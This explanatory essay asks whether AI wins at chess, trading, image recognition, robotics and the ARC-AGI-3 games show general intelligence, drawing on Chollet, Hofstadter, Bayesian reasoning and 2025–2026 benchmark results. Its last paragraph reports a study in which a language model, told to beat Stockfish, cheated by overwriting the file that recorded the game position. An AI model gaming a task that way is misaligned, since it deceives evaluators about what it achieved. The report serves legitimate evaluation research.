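More recently, *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that the usual division between narrow and general intelligence omits a whole stage of development between the two. It holds that benchmarks hide how brittle narrow systems are and how much human tuning they need. It also argues that pursuing general intelligence directly is premature because the abilities it would depend on aren't ready.

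### Chollet on skill and learning

François Chollet's objection that benchmarks only measure skill comes from his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", in which he tried to make this kind of criticism precise. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. Leaving out several weights, his formula averages the following quantity over all the tasks at which a system reaches a given level of skill:

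difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

The difficulty is high when the system must handle situations unlike those it practised on. If practice covered everything in the test, the difficulty is zero, and even an impressive win adds nothing to the score.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task, and its difficulty is 0.5 for both. If one needed 100 units of knowledge and experience and the other needed ten, their scores are 0.5/100 = 0.005 and 0.5/10 = 0.05, so the second is ten times as intelligent on that task. By this standard, Deep Blue scores badly because experts built in so much knowledge of chess. AlphaZero had almost no built-in chess knowledge beyond the rules, but it played about 44 million games while learning. That is about 300 times the 146,000 games a person would play at ten a day for 40 years.

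Part of that difference arises because people already know about plans, threats and opponents when they start the game, and because evolution gave them brains that can learn such things. Both belong in the formula's denominator, but they are very hard to measure in the same units as practice games. The formula therefore works better as a way of thinking about intelligence than as a way of scoring people and machines.

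Learning efficiency matters little when experience is easy to generate. AlphaZero played its 44 million games in nine hours, and a company that could generate unlimited practice for every job could automate every job even with a very inefficient learner. But many important situations are rare or hard to simulate, such as a loss of thrust in both engines soon after take-off or a company in an unusual kind of financial trouble. A system has to handle these with little experience, and wins at chess or drone racing give almost no evidence that it could.

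### Hofstadter's changes of mind

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone at it. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might tell you that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue could only play chess. After it won its first game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. In his view, a machine could play chess well without thinking deeply, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

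He remained sceptical of AI for many years, and in 2022 he was still writing that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. In a 2023 interview he said that newer language models had shaken his beliefs about the mind, and that he now feared machines would soon eclipse people. In 1996 he had stopped treating chess as a test of intelligence without changing his idea of what intelligence is, but by 2023 he was no longer sure of that idea.

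### Is it fair to move the goalposts?

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. John McCarthy, who named the field, complained that "as soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* paraphrases Hofstadter as saying that people do this to preserve humanity's distinction. A friend of its author suggests that people from 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman.

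When people drop a test of intelligence after a machine passes it, some do so out of pride, but there can also be good reasons. In the late 1950s, several experts thought that a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual effort. According to Bostrom, this was perhaps not unreasonable, since chess seemed to require planning, abstract concepts and some insight into an opponent's mind. A special-purpose program then showed that chess could be played successfully without most of these, and anyone who learned this should have changed their mind about what a win at chess shows.

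*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* compares chess with multiplication. Computers are far better than people at multiplication because it takes huge numbers of exact small steps, which brains do badly. Chess partly suits the human brain, but it also rewards looking at thousands of separate lines of play, another thing brains do badly. A machine's win can therefore reflect human weakness at the task as well as machine strength.

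Moravec gives a good reason not to deny that a machine is intelligent just because we understand how it works. Deep Blue's builders saw no intelligence in it because they knew how every part worked, but a neurobiologist looking at a brain through a microscope won't see any there either. By the builders' reasoning, a complete theory of the brain would prove that people aren't intelligent. The fair test is whether a machine's way of doing one task would help with others. Deep Blue's clearly would not, but the methods used by neural networks would to some extent.

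Someone who decides that chess never required intelligence can't consistently cite machines' decades of losses at chess as evidence that they lacked intelligence.

### How much should a win change our minds?

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the disagreement easier to see. Let H be the claim that current AI research will lead to general machine intelligence this century, and suppose someone gives it a probability of 20%. Then a machine beats the world chess champion. The new probability is

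P(H given the win) = P(H) × P(win if H is true) / P(win)

where P(win) adds up the chance of a win in both cases, whether H is true or false.

Suppose the person thinks a win had a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.8 if it is false, because fast computers and clever programmers would probably have beaten the champion anyway. Then

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%

and the win has hardly changed anything. Now suppose the person thinks that, without real progress towards general intelligence, a win had a probability of only 0.1. Then

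0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

All these numbers are invented to illustrate the dispute. Both people expected a win if H is true, but they disagree about how likely a win was if H is false. Hofstadter would have put that probability very low in 1979 and high by 1996. When the AI effect is justified, people are raising that probability because they have learned how the machine won.

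About 0.8 seems right for chess. The spread of neural networks across many tasks should get a lower figure, because fewer people would have expected it if each task needed its own method. A figure of 0.5 raises the probability of H from 20% to 31%, which is a meaningful increase but still leaves H more likely false than true.

A long list of wins can add up to more evidence than a single win, though less than it seems. If each win had a probability of 0.9 if general machine intelligence could follow and 0.8 if it couldn't, ten independent wins would raise the probability that it could follow from 20% to about 45%. But wins by the same method aren't independent. Once we know that neural networks can recognise objects, it's less surprising that they can recognise faces, so the second success should change our minds less than the first.

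Failures are evidence too, and under the same assumptions a failure is stronger evidence than a win. If a machine has a 0.9 chance of winning a contest by some date when H is true and a 0.8 chance when H is false, its chances of failing are 0.1 and 0.2. A failure would then lower the probability of H from 20% to about 11%, and it would take six independent wins to bring it back to 20%. Anyone who counts famous victories but ignores failures over the same period will end up too confident in H.

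The most useful evidence would come from a task that a machine is very unlikely to master without general intelligence. When Bostrom wrote in 2014, many people thought that understanding language as well as an adult was such a task, and that a machine that could do it could also do everything else, or nearly everything. People had once thought the same about chess. To avoid repeating that mistake, we would have to say beforehand how likely a narrow system is to master the task, and then look at how the machine did it.

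## Can general-purpose models now do these tasks?

General-purpose models can attempt nearly all of these tasks, but specialist programs still do most of them better. In public tests up to mid-2026, language models played chess like weak amateurs, and most of those that traded cryptocurrency in a 2025 contest lost money. They have improved fastest at working out an unfamiliar game without instructions, which the specialist programs can't do at all.

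### What carried over from the game programs

AlphaZero needed the exact rules of a game to look ahead. Its successor MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, learned its own model of the game and planned with that. It has three learned functions:

s = h(o)

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

MuZero's function h turns an observation o, such as the picture on a screen, into an internal state s. From that state and a possible action a, g predicts the reward r and the next state s′. For any state, f predicts promising moves p and the eventual result v. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies g three times and then f. Training adjusts all three functions so that their predictions match the rewards the program received, the results that followed and the moves its search rated highest.

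MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a record across 57 Atari games. But it learned each game from scratch, and each Atari game took about 20 billion frames of training, equal to more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. In board games, it also received a list of the legal moves in the current position.

Other researchers had set out to build programs that could play many different games. At yearly competitions from 2005 to 2016, programs received the written rules of games they hadn't played before and had to start playing. These programs could play only games whose rules could be written in a formal language.

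In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, called Gato, on many tasks. The same weights played Atari games, captioned photographs, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 control tasks. But it learned mostly by copying recordings of specialist programs, many of which had been trained by reinforcement learning on a single task. When the researchers left one Atari game out of the initial training, training on the other tasks didn't help Gato learn it later.

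Today's general-purpose models came mainly from a different line of work. A language model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its training penalty is

−Σ ln p(next word | all the words before it)

so it does better if it gives the actual next word a high probability. The text includes proofs, programs, legal judgments and chess commentary, and a model that predicts all of them well has to pick up something about each. Nobody has to write a simulator or choose a reward. The usual network design, the transformer, came from research on machine translation in 2017.

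Reinforcement learning came later. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by having people choose the better of two short clips of a program's behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train language models to follow instructions, with the same learning algorithm that had trained its Dota 2 program. Since 2024, companies have also rewarded models for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in 2025 that this raised one model's score on a mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%.

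AlphaZero's search carried over less well to text. DeepSeek tried a similar tree search and gave up, because text has far more possible continuations than chess and it is hard to train a network to score a half-finished argument. DeepMind had more success with AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in a formal language where a computer checks every step. AlphaProof and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into formal language. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language.

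General-purpose models developed mostly separately from game-playing programs, and the two lines of research merged later. This history counts against the idea that chess and Go programs were early versions of today's models. It fits better with Sutton's argument about general methods, since learning from reward did spread from games to many other tasks.

### Chess between language models

In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning contests, held a chess exhibition for eight general-purpose models. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* lists entrants from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok 4, according to Chessdom, a chess news site. Magnus Carlsen, who commentated on the final, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1200 and Grok 4 at about 800, roughly a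 beginner's level.

A knockout between eight players gives little information about how they rank, so Kaggle also compiled a rating list from many more games. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised over a hundred matches between every pair of models, and the organisers later told Chessdom that they had run more than 40 per pair. The models received the game as text and had no tools. By early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports a significant improvement over the previous generation. These ratings, like those on engine lists, can't be compared with human ratings.

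*ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models in over 800 games. It allows a better comparison with human play because it included Maia-1100, a network trained to imitate people with an online rating of about 1100. No model beat Maia-1100, and *ChessArena* reports that some lost to a program that picked its moves at random. Stockfish beats the best human players. All these tests predate GPT-6 Astra, which may well play better chess, given how much it has improved at mathematics.

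Language models play weakly partly because they have to reconstruct the board from text, whereas a person sees the pieces and an engine stores the position exactly. Even a model with a 99% chance of choosing a legal move each time would have only a 67% chance of playing a 40-move game without an illegal move.

In the 2025 exhibition, Kimi K2 lost its match to o3 because it kept proposing illegal moves. *ChessBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus chose legal moves only 8% of the time on its own and 73% of the time when given a list of them. The paper concludes that the model fails mainly because it loses track of the board. But the model still chose illegal moves about a quarter of the time when it had the list, which suggests that it also has trouble following the list. At 73%, it would have about a 4% chance of making ten legal moves in a row. *ChessBench* names the chatbot Claude itself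 as its writer, so the paper's figures need an independent check.

Language models are built on transformers, which can play chess well when trained for it. In 2024 DeepMind trained a fairly small transformer on 10 million chess games in which Stockfish had scored the possible moves. Without searching ahead, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which very few people reach, but it could only play chess. *ChessArena* also found that a small language model improved substantially after extra training on chess. Developers could therefore make language models much better at chess by training them for it, but the result would be weaker evidence of how well a model handles tasks it wasn't specifically trained for.

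### Trading contests

The best-known trading contest for language models, Alpha Arena, gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies from 18 October to 3 November 2025. They all received the same instructions. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
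| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The contest's website showed worse results, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that GPT-5 lost 63%. The six models together turned $60,000 into $42,298, a loss of about 30%, according to ForkLog's figures. Someone who bought bitcoin on the first day and held it would have roughly broken even.

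The models could borrow to make larger bets, which makes luck more important. If a trader bets ten times the money it has, a 5% fall in the price costs it half its stake. Sixteen days is also far too short to show skill. Even a trader with an excellent Sharpe ratio of 2 would expect a t-statistic of only

2 × √(16/365) ≈ 0.42

when researchers usually look for about 2. Qwen3 Max's gain is therefore very weak evidence that it trades well, and GPT-5's loss is weak evidence that it trades worse than the others.

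The organiser, the company Nof1, ran another round that ended in early December. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* reports that a new version of Grok gained 12% on average over two weeks and made money in all four of the round's competitions. This time the models traded American shares, which rose by a few per cent over roughly the same fortnight, so some of the gain came from the market. The four competitions ran at the same time, so they aren't four independent successes.

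Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* defends live markets as a test because models can memorise the answers to fixed ones. Live markets do avoid that problem, since no model can memorise next week's prices. But the contest also depended on reading series of numbers, which language models don't handle very well, according to Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. He told Benzinga, in *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*, that his company had given the models nothing else.

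StockBench, a longer simulation from 2025, had a similar result. Language models traded large American shares over about four months of recent prices, and most struggled to beat buying the shares and holding them. Investors can also use language models to read company reports or write trading programs, so these results don't show that the models are useless to them.

### Pictures and medical scans

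General-purpose models are closer to the specialists at recognising pictures. An early example is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 and trained on 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's numbers with those for sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. It got 76% of ImageNet photographs right on its first guess without training on any of ImageNet's labelled pictures, matching a standard version of ResNet that had trained on all of them.

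However, CLIP identified only 88% of handwritten digits correctly. A simple formula that multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight did better, and specialist networks identify more than 99% correctly. Almost no captioned pictures on the web look like those digits, and CLIP's broad training did not make up for the lack of similar examples. CLIP was also weak at finding tumours in pictures of lymph nodes.

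Researchers reported in 2024 that models that can talk about pictures did much worse than CLIP on ImageNet, even though many of them contain a network like CLIP. The information was present inside the models, but they hadn't had enough training at turning it into the right category name. Kisel and colleagues corrected ImageNet's labels and showed that some of the remaining gap came from wrong answers in the test, which specialist networks had learned to repeat.

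The medical comparison depends on whether the task is narrow or broad. In 2025 a group of radiologists tested general-purpose models on 50 difficult cases from many parts of the body. Qualified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model at the time, 30%. Later that year Gemini 3 Pro got 51%, slightly more than the trainees, though with 50 cases the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The program in the MASAI trial could not be tested on these cases, because it only reads mammograms. But it was tested in a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, which is much stronger evidence of how a program would do in a hospital than a quiz of 50 chosen cases.

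### Cars, drones and robots

In driving, general-purpose models have mostly been used to help develop specialist systems. In 2024 Waymo described a research system called EMMA, built on Gemini, that turned camera images directly into a planned path. It could handle only a few images at a time, didn't use lidar and needed too much computing to be practical in a car. By the end of 2025 Waymo was using Gemini to help train one part of its driving system to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on the road. Waymo then uses large models of this kind to train smaller ones that are fast enough to run in the car. In 2026 it also began using a general video-generating model from Google to simulate events its cars rarely encounter, such as tornadoes.

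Large models are even harder to use on small, fast drones. If a language model took one second to answer, MonoRace's drone would fly 28 metres at top speed without a new command, whereas its tiny network sends 500 commands a second. A language model could still help by choosing a route beforehand or writing the software that trains the drone's controller.

A robot benchmark from November 2026 shows this division of labour. The testing company Artificial Analysis had nine general-purpose models write code to direct a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs at each of ten tasks, then attempted them with the rooms and lighting changed. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for steering the robot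 around packages in a warehouse.

Handling objects was much harder. No model got a single piece of laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models put away five dishes in total. The models that moved a box onto a shelf all squeezed it between the robot's palms because they couldn't get the robot's fingers to grip reliably.

The software between a model and a robot can matter as much as the model. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, the company Robocurve asked GPT-6 Astra to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. After Robocurve let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all ten attempts and took a median of four minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the model was the same in both cases, so its earlier failures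 didn't reflect only its intelligence.

### Learning unfamiliar games

Chess, driving and recognition all have large sets of examples that a system can learn from. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from a foundation that François Chollet co-founded, tests whether a system can learn something new. Each of its environments is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player has to try actions, work out what they do, infer the goal and plan how to reach it.

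ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test counts actions as well as completed levels. A system that tries everything until something works will use many more actions than one that has understood the game. About 500 members of the public provided the human baseline, which for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This baseline is fairly demanding because it leaves out anyone who gave up. Every environment was solvable by people, though not everyone necessarily solved all of them.

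| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Software connecting it to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | OpenAI's own context management |

The March figure, the best score when the benchmark came out, is from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Progress was uneven at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of only 0.43% and 0.18% for those two newer models. Claude Opus 5 then scored nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

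The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and sends the model's actions back. On the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and compresses long histories.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that leaving out each company's special settings keeps the comparison fair.

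Both positions are reasonable. The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models with one another, but the harness that retains reasoning seems fairer for comparing a model with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago as they play. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes that second harness as proprietary software that rivals can't use. That is a good reason not to rank companies by the 99.9% score, but a weak reason to doubt that Astra learned the games.

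Memory made a large difference to Astra's score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's context management and reasoning turned off, 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at the highest reasoning setting. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra still scored about eight times as high as Sol, a very large improvement in two months.

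With its reasoning retained, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after models could finish the games. Astra was much more expensive, though. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, compared with about $13 for each game a person attempted, before bonuses.

More models have since scored highly. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, all in November 2026. It doesn't give the harness for each score, but its entry for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter result, so the November scores shouldn't be compared with Astra's 62.7%. Many smaller models still score near zero. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on the static puzzles of the first ARC benchmark and 0.42% on ARC-AGI-3.

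These results partly address Chollet's complaint that benchmarks measure skill instead of learning, because counting actions measures how much experience of a new game a system needs. The count leaves out the experience the system already had, which his definition of intelligence also takes into account, and these models have trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes. Developers also had six months to practise on the benchmark's public games, though these scores come from unpublished games.

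OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at Astra's launch that people might look back on the model as the point when AGI arrived. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but did not claim that Astra is AGI. It had said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove a model was AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals. GPT-6.2 got a perfect score on these games but couldn't load the washing machine.

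### When a model uses or writes a specialist program

A language model with access to Stockfish could beat any person at chess by giving it each position and playing the move it suggests. That would be useful, and it would show that the model can recognise a chess problem and pick the right tool. But the chess skill would be Stockfish's, the result of decades of human work, and having Stockfish would not help the model play a game that has no engine.

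It's more impressive when a model writes the specialist program itself, work that people did for chess, driving and drone racing. In another of ARC Prize's tests, GPT-6 Astra could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, another to predict the guards' patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. The game was new, so there was no finished solver to copy.

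A model's ability to build specialist systems matters more to the claim of generality than whether it can play good chess unaided. A model that can build a good specialist for most new tasks could do a great deal even if it were mediocre at each task by itself. Success at a famous task is weaker evidence, because a model that writes a chess engine may be reproducing one of the many published examples. The best tests therefore use tasks that nobody has solved in public.

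The method doesn't always require a leading model. A small, freely available language model that treated each game as a programming problem won first place in an earlier contest (ARC Prize, 2026). The method also works outside puzzles. In 2023, researchers led by Nvidia had GPT-4 write the reward functions for training simulated robots, a job that normally takes expert trial and error. GPT-4's reward functions led to better results than the experts' on 83% of 29 tasks. The resulting controllers were ordinary specialists that could run fast without GPT-4.

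Comparing a model with people is harder when the model has tools. ARC Prize's human testers could not run code or take notes, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results with tools as the combined performance of the model and its software. A fair comparison would give people the same tools and enough time to use them.

A model with access to a computer can also win without doing the task. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group, asked language models to beat Stockfish and let them run commands on the machine where the game was stored. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%, for example by overwriting the file that recorded the position. A tester who looked only at the results would have counted the games in which cheating succeeded as wins at chess.
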